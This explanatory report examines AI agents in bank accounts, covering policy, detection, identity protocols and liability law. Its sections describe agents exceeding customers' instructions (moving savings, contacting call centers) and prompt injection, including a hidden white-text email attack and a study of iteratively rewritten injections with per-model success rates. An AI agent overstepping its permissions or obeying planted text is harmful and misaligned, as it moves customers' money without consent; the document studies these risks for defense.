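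The argument for letting customers choose their agents starts with the fact that the money is theirs. People can already give a relative or a lawyer a power of attorney to pay their bills, and the bank doesn't choose that person. Banks also compete with outside agents. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* counts lobbying and lawsuits over section 1033 among the ways banks have defended themselves against companies that use their customers' data. If the bank alone decides which agents are safe, it can keep out a good agent because it competes with the bank, and give security as the reason. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* links this to data portability, since people who can take their data elsewhere are harder to lock in.

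Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, turned that case into a bill, the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on 21 July 2026. The bill would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an AI agent of their choice. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), covers services with more than 50 million US customers and includes personal finance in its list of businesses, so it would probably apply to Chase. The agent could manage a user's "account settings" and "electronic commerce decisions" on the same terms as the user. The draft doesn't expressly mention payments from a bank account, and a bank would certainly argue that it doesn't cover them.

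Under the draft, a bank could still set security standards and turn away an agent that failed them. It would have to give the agent's maker its reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission, which could overrule it. Makers would have to register with the commission, keep records of what their agents did, act in the user's interest and not use the data for advertising. Even someone running an agent at home for personal use appears to have to register.

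Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee in July and could change considerably there. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services attorneys say the growing use of AI agents in financial transactions could strain existing consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

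Neither the European rules nor Warner's bill would force a bank to admit an unidentified agent using a customer's password. The bill assumes that agents use a separate connection through which the bank can identify them and cut them off. JPMorgan's refusal of password logins is therefore easy to defend, even for someone who thinks customers should choose their own agents.

A policy that offers agents no way to start a payment is harder to defend. The bank worries that an agent may do something the customer didn't intend, and the European procedure deals with much of that by showing the customer the amount and the payee before any money moves. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because people approve things without reading them, but it makes the outcome depend less on whether the bank trusts the agent. JPMorgan already has to work with this procedure in Britain.

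## What can go wrong when an agent holds a customer's login

JPMorgan objects to password logins because of what an agent might do once inside an account. The agent might misread the customer's instruction or go beyond it. A stranger might trick it with text planted on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Thieves might also break into the company that stores the password. The evidence is by far the strongest for prompt injection, and it supports the bank's caution. The evidence for the other dangers comes mostly from anecdotes and unnamed sources, and nobody seems to have published a figure for the money customers have lost through agents.

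### Misreading the instruction

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the $140 electricity bill. The agent logs in to the bank, finds two payees with the electricity company's name, one for the customer's home and one for an apartment the customer rents out, and picks the wrong one. Or it might pay the total balance of $310, which includes a disputed charge, instead of the $140 due this month. If the page freezes after it presses the payment button, the agent may press again and pay twice. The bank sees a customer with the right password paying a familiar company, so none of these payments looks like fraud.

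There seems to be no good public measurement of how often agents make wrong payments. A useful test would give agents thousands of ordinary bills, including some with duplicate payees and frozen pages, and count the wrong payments. Research on browser agents has concentrated on deliberate attacks instead. The closest thing to evidence for Muse is an anecdote about one purchase. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) describes a test in which Muse successfully bought tank tops from Amazon while other products were in the basket.

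Muse's approval step for purchases should catch some errors. A customer who expects to pay $140 will probably notice $310 on the screen, but could easily approve a payment to the wrong payee when two have the same name. Such mistakes are usually recoverable, since a utility will normally credit an overpayment to the next bill, but the customer may be short of money in the meantime.

### Doing more than the customer asked

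An agent can understand an instruction and still go too far. A customer might say, "Make sure my bills are never late." The agent finds the checking account $90 short, moves money out of savings, turns on automatic payments and phones the electricity company to ask for a later due date. Each step serves the goal, but the customer never agreed to any of them. Loose instructions leave more for the agent to decide, and being able to give them is much of the appeal of a personal agent.

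The main evidence that this happens in real bank accounts is the Axios report of 22 October 2026, in which unnamed sources described outside agents that seemed to exceed their instructions. Mills added that some agents had contacted bank call centers. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, and banks were planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access in the worst case.

The report gave no figures for accounts, payments or money, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, as EconoTimes noted. Morgan Stanley's denial that it had observed rogue agents is narrow. A customer's agent that logs in with the customer's password and does exactly what it was told is not rogue, so Morgan Stanley could have seen many such agents and its denial would still be true.

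Another weakness in the claim about exceeding instructions is that the bank never sees the instructions a customer gives to Muse or another agent. Mills reported that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. Unless the customer complained, a bank that says an agent went beyond its instructions is inferring this from odd behavior. An agent's call to a call center could alarm the bank even though the customer had asked for it.

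Mills gave a calmer account the next day in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), saying that many of the cases were just customers giving a login to an unvetted agent. The Axios report is therefore fairly good evidence that outside agents are using customers' logins, but much weaker evidence of how often they disobey. Such disobedience is plausible, since Hong mentions several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents accessed websites without permission.

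### Instructions planted where the agent will read them

An AI model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

An attacker might target the electricity payment by emailing the customer a fake notice from the electricity company. A line in white text on a white background says that the company has changed banks and that AI assistants must send this month's payment to a new account. The customer doesn't see this line, but the agent reads it when checking the mailbox for the amount of the bill. The agent then adds the new account as a payee and sends the attacker $140.

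*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, used instructions hidden in a web page to attack Comet, a competing browser with a built-in AI agent from Perplexity. The team put the instructions in white text and in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display. When the user asked Comet to summarize the page, it followed the instructions and fetched one-time codes from the user's email or opened banking portals. One-time codes protect an account because a thief who has the password usually can't read the customer's messages. An agent with access to both the password and the mailbox removes that protection, and Meta promotes Muse for handling email.

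Attackers already plant such text on ordinary sites. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Perplexity, searched web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters flagged about 1.1 million pages as suspicious, and three AI models each voted twice on whether a page really tried to redirect an agent. Of those pages, 58,036 got at least four yes votes out of six. That is about 5% of pages that already looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how common injections are on the web as a whole. Many of the injections may have had a less serious aim than theft, such as getting an agent to prefer one product. But fake policy updates and fake verification requests were among the frequent kinds, and either would suit an attack on a bank customer.

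The team then measured how often injections worked. They gave seven AI models the same 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the pages, files and messages each task needed. The first attempt on each task used the injection as the team had found it. If it failed, another AI model studied what the agent had done and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The team decided beforehand what counted as success. Some attacks only had to change the agent's answer to the user, while others had to change something in the sandbox, as a payment would change a bank account.

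| Model | Success with the original text | Success after rewriting | Success after rewriting, where the attack had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
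| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column matters most to a bank. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted these attacks much better than the other models, but a patient attacker succeeded on about one task in 13. The differences between models are also a problem for JPMorgan, because a bank that sees only a correct password can't know which model is logging in.

These rates don't predict losses. Every page in the test contained an attack, the test ran in a sandbox rather than at a bank, and newer models were available by October. The team didn't test Muse, which has extra controls. The attacking software could also read the agent's response after each failure, which a thief can't do with a stranger's agent. But a thief could sign up for the same agent, test the text in private until it worked, and then send it out.

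Other results from 2026 look far more reassuring. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written versions of attacks from earlier papers, which had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, on multi-step web tasks. None of 140 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban argues that the earlier rates were high mostly because software had optimized the attacks' wording, and that the highest rates came from models that have since been retired.

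The two sets of results are consistent, because recent models resist most attacks with fixed wording but often fail against attacks that someone keeps revising. The risk to a bank customer therefore depends on how much effort attackers will make, and access to bank accounts would be worth a lot of effort to them. Saban also found that the same two models followed planted instructions up to 100% of the time when they worked as coding agents. A model that resists attacks in a browser may therefore not resist them when it reaches an account another way.

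A second AI model can check what the first one reads or does, as Sentinel does for Muse. Chen and colleagues found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognized the page as an attack when asked about it separately. A checker could therefore catch many attacks that get past the agent doing the work. But checkers also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model they tried, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, and an agent that stopped at one page in seven would be tiresome to use. A small detector trained for the job wrongly flagged between 1% and 7%.

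Nobody involved regards prompt injection as solved. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the AI developers' industry body, lists defenses against prompt injection among the work developers still have to do. *Building Browser Agents* treats even a minimal failure rate as unacceptable for an agent with access to banking. That standard is too strict, since banks accept some risk of fraud on every card they issue. But banks have decades of data on card fraud, which lets them set aside money for it, and they have no comparable data on agents.

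### A breach at the company that stores the password

An agent that pays a monthly bill needs the password each time, so some company has to store it. Muse keeps logins in an encrypted vault and gives the AI model substitute tokens, according to Mathrubhumi. A thief who broke into such a vault and could decrypt it would have working logins for customers of many banks. The thief could try them on each bank's website, where one-time codes would be the main remaining protection, even for customers who had followed every bank instruction except the one about sharing passwords.

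This concern was part of Amazon's dispute with Meta. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse late on 20 September 2026, after asking Meta to remove its site from the assistant entirely. Besides the apparent capture of credentials, Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would be using the store and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Muse could also open a user's account pages and purchase history on request. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon regarded this as an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts.

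The News International asked Meta for comment and printed no reply. Meta's claim at launch that Muse cannot see passwords doesn't contradict Amazon's complaint, because the system around the AI model still has to capture a password to reuse it. Hiding the password from the model also doesn't protect it from a thief who breaks into the vault where it is stored.

Deutscher reports that when Amazon acted, Meta itself could in theory still get at the data in a user's copy of Muse. The company was testing a version that would make such access impossible and planned to release it later in the year. The new version would also reduce the danger from a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's access.

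Amazon also had commercial reasons to keep Muse out, since it sells through its own shopping assistant and would rather deal with customers directly. Neither Deutscher nor The News International mentions any theft of credentials from Muse. The dispute shows that a large company considered the risk serious enough to cite in public, but it does not show that Muse's vault is insecure.

In news coverage of Dimon's remarks, Hong also cites a September 2026 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a crime campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly worked together. They breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. According to the note, criminals can already obtain this capability easily and are using it against retailers.

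This threat differs from that of a customer's own agent because criminals ran those agents against companies' systems, and no cardholder had authorized them. JPMorgan could block every personal agent without preventing such a campaign. The note is only indirectly relevant to Muse. If AI makes it easier to break into companies, a store of bank passwords becomes more dangerous for anyone to keep.

### What a limited token would prevent

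All four dangers are worse with a password than with an open banking token, because the bank itself enforces the token's limits and doesn't have to trust the agent to obey them.

| What goes wrong | If the agent has the password | If the agent has a view-only token |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the instruction | It pays the wrong bill or the wrong amount | It gives the customer wrong information |
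| It goes beyond the instruction | It can empty savings, add payees or change settings | The bank refuses any request outside the permission |
| A prompt injection misleads it | It can send money to the attacker | It can reveal the data the customer shared |
| Thieves breach the company | They get logins that work on the bank's website | They get account data, and perhaps tokens that the bank can cancel |

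A view-only token still leaves some risk. A criminal who stole one could use years of transactions to impersonate the customer or write a convincing scam message about, for example, their electricity bill. If the token also gives access to account and routing numbers, the thief could try to debit the account from outside the bank.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" for developers, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities in the same session: reading material from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that reads email while logged in to a bank has all three, so under the rule a person should supervise it.

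Replacing the password with a view-only token removes the most dangerous part of the third ability, the agent's power to change the bank account. But Muse can still send email, so a hidden instruction might get it to send the account history to a stranger unless Sentinel stopped the message.

### One flaw in many accounts

A flaw in an agent's model that makes it pay a bill twice could affect every customer who uses the agent, while a customer who carelessly pays twice affects only one account. Muse passed 730,000 downloads within five days of its launch, according to Deutscher, and its users depend on the same company's software.

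Suppose a million customers each have an agent pay ten bills a month, and one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, for a total of 10,000 wrong payments a month. If the causes are unrelated, the bank gets a steady 330 or so complaints a day and can hire enough staff to deal with them. If a model update makes the agents mishandle one common payment page, all 10,000 complaints could arrive in a single morning, which the bank can't plan for even though the average loss is the same.

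The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that customers' use of different agents limits the damage less than one would expect, because a trick that works on Muse may also work on its competitors. Their attacks succeeded on 314 of the 1,024 tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the hardest of the seven models to mislead, and on 284 of those tasks they also succeeded against all six other models. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the overall success rates would imply only about 127 such tasks.

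Some of the overlap must come from tasks that are easier to attack. The result shows that models from different companies tend to be vulnerable in the same situations, but not that one text would fool all seven, because the team rewrote the injections for each model. The overlap is presumably larger within one product, where everybody's agent runs on the same few models.

One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single company can repair it. Once Meta learns that a certain hidden sentence misleads Muse, it can correct the problem for all users within days, which is not possible when a million people fall for the same scam.

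### Compared with people's own mistakes

One objection is that a bank that blocks agents because they sometimes fail is holding them to a standard its customers don't meet. People also pay the wrong bill, type an extra zero and send money to criminals. US consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. An agent doesn't forget a due date, and it may be less likely than a person to be fooled by a caller who claims to be the police. It can also compare an electricity bill with the previous twelve before paying it, which few customers do.

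The argument is good, and it shows that making some mistakes isn't enough reason to ban agents. But it assumes that the agent's mistakes replace the customer's, and some of them are new. A customer who uses an agent keeps the old password and can still fall for a scam, or can be talked into telling the agent to pay the scammer. The agent can also be fooled by text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white text on a white background. It makes the customer safer only if the mistakes it prevents would have cost more than the new ones it makes.

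Nobody can yet do that calculation with public data. The $12.5 billion covers many kinds of fraud but leaves out unreported fraud and honest errors such as paying twice. There is no matching total for agents. Axios gave no losses, and laboratory attack success rates can't be used to estimate them unless we know how often agents in real use face attacks aimed at bank accounts. A fair comparison would measure losses per thousand payments for agents and for customers paying similar bills.

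Banks are in the best position to measure how often sessions involving agents lead to disputed payments. They know which payments customers dispute, and some already count at least some of agents' login attempts. A bank could compare the dispute rate in sessions where it later found an agent with the rate in ordinary sessions. The sample would be skewed because agents that cause trouble are easier to notice, but it would be better than the evidence available now. JPMorgan has not published such a comparison, and neither has Meta, which knows what its users asked Muse to do.

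## How a bank tells an AI agent from its customer

A bank has to recognize AI agents before it can block them or even count their mistakes. A correct password doesn't distinguish an agent from the customer, because the customer gave the agent the password. Banks therefore look for indirect signs of software, but these are so unreliable that blocking every suspicious login would also lock out many real customers. Agents could identify themselves instead, and Meta, Visa and others have published ways to do it. The bank would then know who is making the request and what the customer allowed, but not whether the agent will do the job properly.

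### What a correct password leaves open

When a login has the right username, password and one-time code, the bank still has to work out whether software is using the account, whose software it is, and what the customer allowed it to do. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. Some agents work inside the customer's own browser or phone, so the bank may receive the same cookies, device details and account identity it would receive from the customer.

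Suppose JPMorgan correctly concludes that software is paying a customer's $140 electricity bill. The software could be Muse following the customer's instructions, a script the customer wrote, or a thief's program using a stolen password. Even if the bank knew it was Muse, it wouldn't see those instructions. Loosemore writes that bot detection can sometimes indicate automation but can't reliably show that the customer delegated the task.

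JPMorgan's October policy avoids some of this difficulty. The bank still has to detect when an outside agent is using a customer's password, but if it turns away every agent it detects, it doesn't need to know what the customer asked the agent to do.

### Signs of software

Muse runs in the cloud, so its logins should come from a data center rather than the customer's home, which makes the network address a useful clue. But cloud companies share addresses among their clients and reassign them, and a list of known addresses is out of date within a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A customer who connects through an employer's network can also appear to be in a data center. Browsers also send a line of text naming themselves, but nothing proves that it is true. Lohe and Allen warn in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post from the internet security company Cloudflare,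 that relying on the address and this text leads sites to misclassify traffic.

A bank can also check whether the customer has used the device before. This check wrongly flags customers who log in on a new phone or a borrowed laptop, and it misses an agent that works in the customer's usual browser.

A bank can also look at behavior. Software may fill in a form instantly, never move the mouse, or go straight to a page that people usually reach by browsing. But a password manager also fills in forms instantly, and a blind customer who uses a screen reader may never move a mouse. Mistaking customers for agents on this basis would disproportionately affect disabled people. An agent that only checks a balance also leaves the bank little behavior to judge.

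When a login looks suspicious, the bank can ask for more proof, such as a new code or a fingerprint. This works well against thieves, who usually don't have the customer's phone, but badly against personal agents, because the customer wants the agent to get in and will pass on the code. Customers who have changed their phone number may fail the check themselves.

Banks can combine these clues into a score and act when it passes a threshold they choose. A lower threshold catches more agents but also stops more customers by mistake.

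### A million logins

No bank seems to have published its error rates for detecting agents, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a bank handles a million logins, each by or for a different customer, and agents make 1% of them. The bank's detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

The detector stops 9,000 of the 10,000 agents. It also stops 1% of the 990,000 people, or 9,900 customers, so 52% of the 18,900 logins it stops belong to people typing their own passwords. This share is high even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one person, because people outnumber agents 99 to 1.

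The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

| Share of logins made by agents | Agents stopped | Agents missed | Customers stopped | Customers as a share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

In autumn 2026, agents' real share of logins was probably nearer the top of the table. Muse's early downloads equaled less than 1% of JPMorgan's US customers, and few of them can have led to a Chase login. If each of the bank's 86 million US customers logged in once a month, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people would stop about 850,000 of them every month. A bank would need a much lower rate of false alarms before it could refuse logins automatically. At 0.1%, the detector in the example would stop only 990 customers in a million logins, but a lower rate usually means missing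 more agents.

The bank could ask flagged customers for another code instead of refusing them. Most of the 9,900 customers would be delayed by only half a minute, but many of the 9,000 agents would also get in because their users would give them the code.

Another option is to focus on what a login is used for. Loosemore recommends that organizations limit consequential actions and ask the customer to confirm them, whether or not they can detect an agent. A bank that asked for approval of a payment in its own app, as European banks do, would protect the payment even if it had failed to detect the agent. The request would have to reach the customer directly, because the check would fail if the agent could approve the payment itself.

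### Signed requests and lists of known agents

An agent can use a cryptographic signature to prove where it comes from. Its operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key. A bank can use the public key to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key, which is much stronger evidence of the agent's origin than a network address.

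Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, is the main standard for such signatures. Each signature carries a creation time and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours apart. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, so that a copied request soon stops working. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests. It calls the system experimental and still advises websites to rely mainly on address checks.

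The standard is unfinished. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, became a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, only on 1 September 2026. Some of its features would matter to a bank:

- The signature has to cover the website's domain, but covers the content of a message only if the agent adds it. A payment order's amount normally travels in that content. A basic signature could therefore show that an agent contacted the bank without proving that it asked to send $140.
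- If a thief steals a private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its website. Each site keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy.
- Amazon's service for running agents signs with a key that belongs to the service. A bank would learn that the request came through Amazon, but not which developer built the agent.

Anyone can publish a key, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar company is little help to a bank. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, developers register their agents with Visa, which keeps a directory of their public keys. Shops check each signature against that directory. Lohe and Allen, whose company helped develop the system, explain that the signature also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. It includes a single-use number, so a shop can reject a copy. The agent can also send payment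 details and data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the shop, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a shop has to establish whether it recognizes an agent, whether the agent acts for a specific user, and whether the agent has valid instructions from that user. A bank could ask the same questions. But Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* is written for merchants and the companies that run their websites. The protocol helps a shop accept a card payment from an agent, but it doesn't give the agent access to a checking account.

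### Poppy, the protocol from Meta and Sierra

Fortune asked Meta whether Muse could still help with money if more banks blocked agents. Hong reports that Meta declined to answer but said it was developing the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, with Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service. The two companies announced Poppy on 6 October 2026, a week before Dimon's remarks. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page.

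Poppy is meant to replace the choice between blocking an agent and letting it do everything the customer can. At a bank that adopted it, a visit would go roughly like this, based on the protocol's own site, Personal Agent Protocol:

1. The bank publishes a file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the connections it offers and the permissions an agent may request.
2. The agent reads the file and starts a session as a guest. It might ask about interest rates, but it can't see any account.
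3. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both.
4. The bank gives the agent a short-lived token for the session. The same session covers the bank's website, its data connections and conversations with the bank's own AI agent, if it has one.
5. The agent keeps its access until the customer or the bank withdraws it.

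Poppy's sign-in uses OAuth, like Plaid's connection to Chase, but it also identifies the agent, and the permission can include making changes. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that an outside developer, Datalayer, built from the first draft. The agent has its own keys and signs its sessions. Each company receives a different identifier for the same user, so two companies can't use it to match their records.

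The early draft of the Personal Agent Protocol gave customers little more than a choice between letting an agent view information and letting it make changes. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the release, reports that companies define narrower permissions in version 1.0 and can mark those that allow irreversible changes. A bank could presumably let an agent pay the electricity company without letting it add new payees.

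Poppy has two gaps that would matter to JPMorgan. It allows a company to let the agent sign in with the customer's email and password, so JPMorgan would have to leave that option off to prevent credential sharing. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still only planned in November. A bank could confirm that the customer had let an agent make changes, but version 1.0 had no standard way to prove that the customer had approved this particular $140 payment.

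Mercury, which offers online banking to businesses and individuals, has adopted Poppy. Its customers can have an agent check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after they pass the account's approval rules. This shows that a bank account need not be view-only for agents, though Mercury is far smaller than JPMorgan. Synchrony, a large card lender, also appears among the adopters, but 박정환 points out that the announcement describes it as only exploring the idea.

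Sierra's other figures are less impressive than they sound. Poppy is switched on for everyone who uses Muse and for every shop on Shopify, but Shopify publishes the file automatically, without its shops having to decide anything. When 박정환 checked on 17 November, Mercury and three Shopify shops were still publishing files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

### Poppy and Visa's protocol compared

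poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an independent guide, divides the work simply. Visa's signatures show a company which agent has arrived, while Poppy shows which customer sent it and whether it may change anything. The division isn't exact, since Poppy's agents also sign and Visa's can carry information about the customer, but it reflects what each protocol does best.

They also differ in who decides which agents to trust. Visa approves agents for every shop that relies on its directory, while Poppy lets each company choose which agents to admit. JPMorgan would probably prefer to choose for itself, given Dimon's objection to "just any" agent, but it would then have to assess the agents' developers instead of relying on Visa to do so.

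A bank could use both Visa's protocol and Poppy. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) called them rivals, but Stripe and Shopify had joined both, and by November Visa's logo was among those of Poppy's partners. In December, *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) still described the field as a land grab. A bank that builds a connection for one standard now may have to rebuild it if another wins, which is a reasonable excuse for moving slowly.

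### Known agents that misbehave

A registry or licence can give a bank assurance about an agent's developer, but not about what the agent will do. A hidden instruction on a web page can mislead an agent even if it has registered, signed its request and obtained the customer's permission. The agent would then sign a payment to the attacker with its genuine key and pass every identity check. The bank could still refuse a payment outside the customer's permission, but if that permission covered new payees, the payment would look legitimate.

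Identifying agents would still make bad behavior easier to deal with. If a bank knew which sessions belonged to Muse, it could count the disputes they led to and suspend Muse after a faulty update without affecting other agents.

An official connection for agents would not remove the need for detection, and could make detection less accurate. Suppose half of the 10,000 agents in the million-login example moved to an official connection. The detector would stop 4,500 of the remaining 5,000, but it would still stop 9,900 customers, who would now make up 69% of the logins it stopped. The bank would then have good reason to raise its threshold, even though more agents would get through.

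Banks partly influence how many agents identify themselves. If a bank blocks every agent that does so, developers gain nothing by having their agents identify themselves. The safer route JPMorgan has promised would therefore also help the bank know which agents its customers use, provided that agents can do enough through it to make it worth using.

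## Who pays when an agent moves money wrongly

Dimon said in October that liability would transfer to customers who let an agent into their accounts. He was partly right. Under US law, customers usually bear the loss when an agent they gave a password to makes a mistake. The bank usually bears most of the loss when a thief uses a stolen password, even one stolen from the agent's maker, and a consumer's account terms can't change that. It is unclear who pays when hidden text on a web page misleads an agent. Citi's terms make the customer responsible in all of these situations, which is probably more than a court would enforce.

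### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Regulation E, the CFPB's rule under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, sets how consumers and banks split losses from electronic transfers. It covers debit cards, ACH debits and bill payments through a bank's website, but not credit cards, business accounts or, in general, wire transfers.

The rule limits a consumer's loss only if the transfer was unauthorized. Under the current text, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received "no benefit" from it. If an agent pays a $140 electricity bill twice and the company credits the extra payment to the next bill, the customer has benefited, so the second payment probably doesn't count as unauthorized.

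The definition excludes transfers by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer. The CFPB describes an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" that the consumer can use to start transfers, and an online banking password fits that description. So a customer who gives a nephew the password can't demand a refund from the bank if the nephew sends himself $3,000.

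According to Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, this exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. Disconnecting the bank in Muse doesn't notify the bank, so the customer would probably still be liable if the agent kept using the password. If the customer phones the bank to say the agent is no longer authorized, any later transfer by the agent should be the bank's loss.

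Under the Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone, such as a family member or coworker, both a password and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. The liability lasts until the bank has notice. *AI in banking*, a post from the banking software company Backbase, gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's payment card to buy a sandwich and buys a Tesla. The card's owner can't ask the bank for the money back.

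Under the same official interpretation, however, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. In questions and answers from 13 December 2021, the Bureau applied this to scammers who trick customers into revealing their login details and then use them. OBA (2022), a bankers' association, called the Bureau's reading unfavorable to banks and noted that it was meant to clarify existing rules rather than write new ones.

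It is unclear whether the Bureau still stood by those answers in late 2026, because it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025. A withdrawal would probably make little difference to someone who gave a password to a scammer, since the official interpretation carries more legal weight than the answers. It could matter more in cases involving agents, where lawyers have to argue by analogy and any guidance is useful.

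### How much of an unauthorized loss the consumer bears

The consumer's share depends on how quickly they report the loss:

| When the customer reports a stolen password | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | The amounts above, plus any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

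Suppose a thief takes $3,000 in February, and on 1 March the bank sends a statement showing the transfer. The customer doesn't read it. On 10 May the thief takes another $2,000, and the customer notices and calls the bank the next day. The customer loses at most $50 of the first $3,000, because they called promptly after learning of the theft. But the 60 days ran out on 30 April, so they could lose the whole $2,000 if the bank proves that an earlier call would have prevented the second theft. A customer who relies on an agent to watch the account and stops reading statements is more exposed to such a loss.

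A bank can't charge a customer even $50 for an unauthorized transfer unless it has already given them a summary of their liability, the contact details for reporting a loss, and a list of its business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If the transfer involved an access device, the customer must also have accepted the device. BankersOnline adds that the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply when a criminal applies for online access in the name of a customer who never asked for it.

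Carelessness doesn't increase the consumer's share of the loss. The official interpretation of Regulation E says that writing a PIN on a debit card may be negligent under state law, but the regulation's liability limits still apply. A bank therefore can't refuse a refund merely because the customer was foolish to give an AI company a password. It has to show that the customer authorized the transfer, or that the person who made it got the password from the customer.

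The bank also has the burden of proof. When a customer reports an unauthorized transfer, the bank must investigate within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. No agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, though a bank can promise more protection than the act provides.

### Whether an agent is a "person"

Regulation E applies to transfers by a "person", which the text that Lexaris reproduces defines as "a natural person or an organization". Muse is neither, though Meta is an organization. This apparent gap probably doesn't help a customer whose agent makes a mistake.

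A court could treat Muse as a tool, like a web browser. The customer would then have made the payment, and no other person would have started it. Or a court could decide that Meta made the payment through Muse. Meta would then be another person who started it, but the exclusion would apply because the customer gave Meta the password. Either way, the customer bears the loss when Muse picks the wrong payee. To win, the customer would need to show that the transfer was started by someone else to whom they hadn't given the password.

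The customer could reply with a weak argument, that the official interpretation was meant for relatives and coworkers. A court might limit the interpretation for that reason, since few people can judge how far to trust an AI model the way they can with a nephew. But the exclusion itself covers any person, including a company, regardless of how well the consumer knows them.

Another open question is whether a customer who types a password into Muse's browser has "furnished" it to Meta. Meta's systems store the password and use it to log in, so a court would probably find that Meta has it. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may not have given the password to anyone, and a court would more naturally treat that agent as a tool.

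A view-only connection through Plaid avoids the problem, because the customer hasn't given anyone an access device and keeps the usual protection against theft.

### The different rule for credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50, no matter how late the cardholder reports it. Cardholders often lose nothing, because the cap falls to zero if a thief used only the card number online, and Visa and Mastercard have their own zero-liability policies. Regulation E governs debit cards, including those with a Visa or Mastercard logo.

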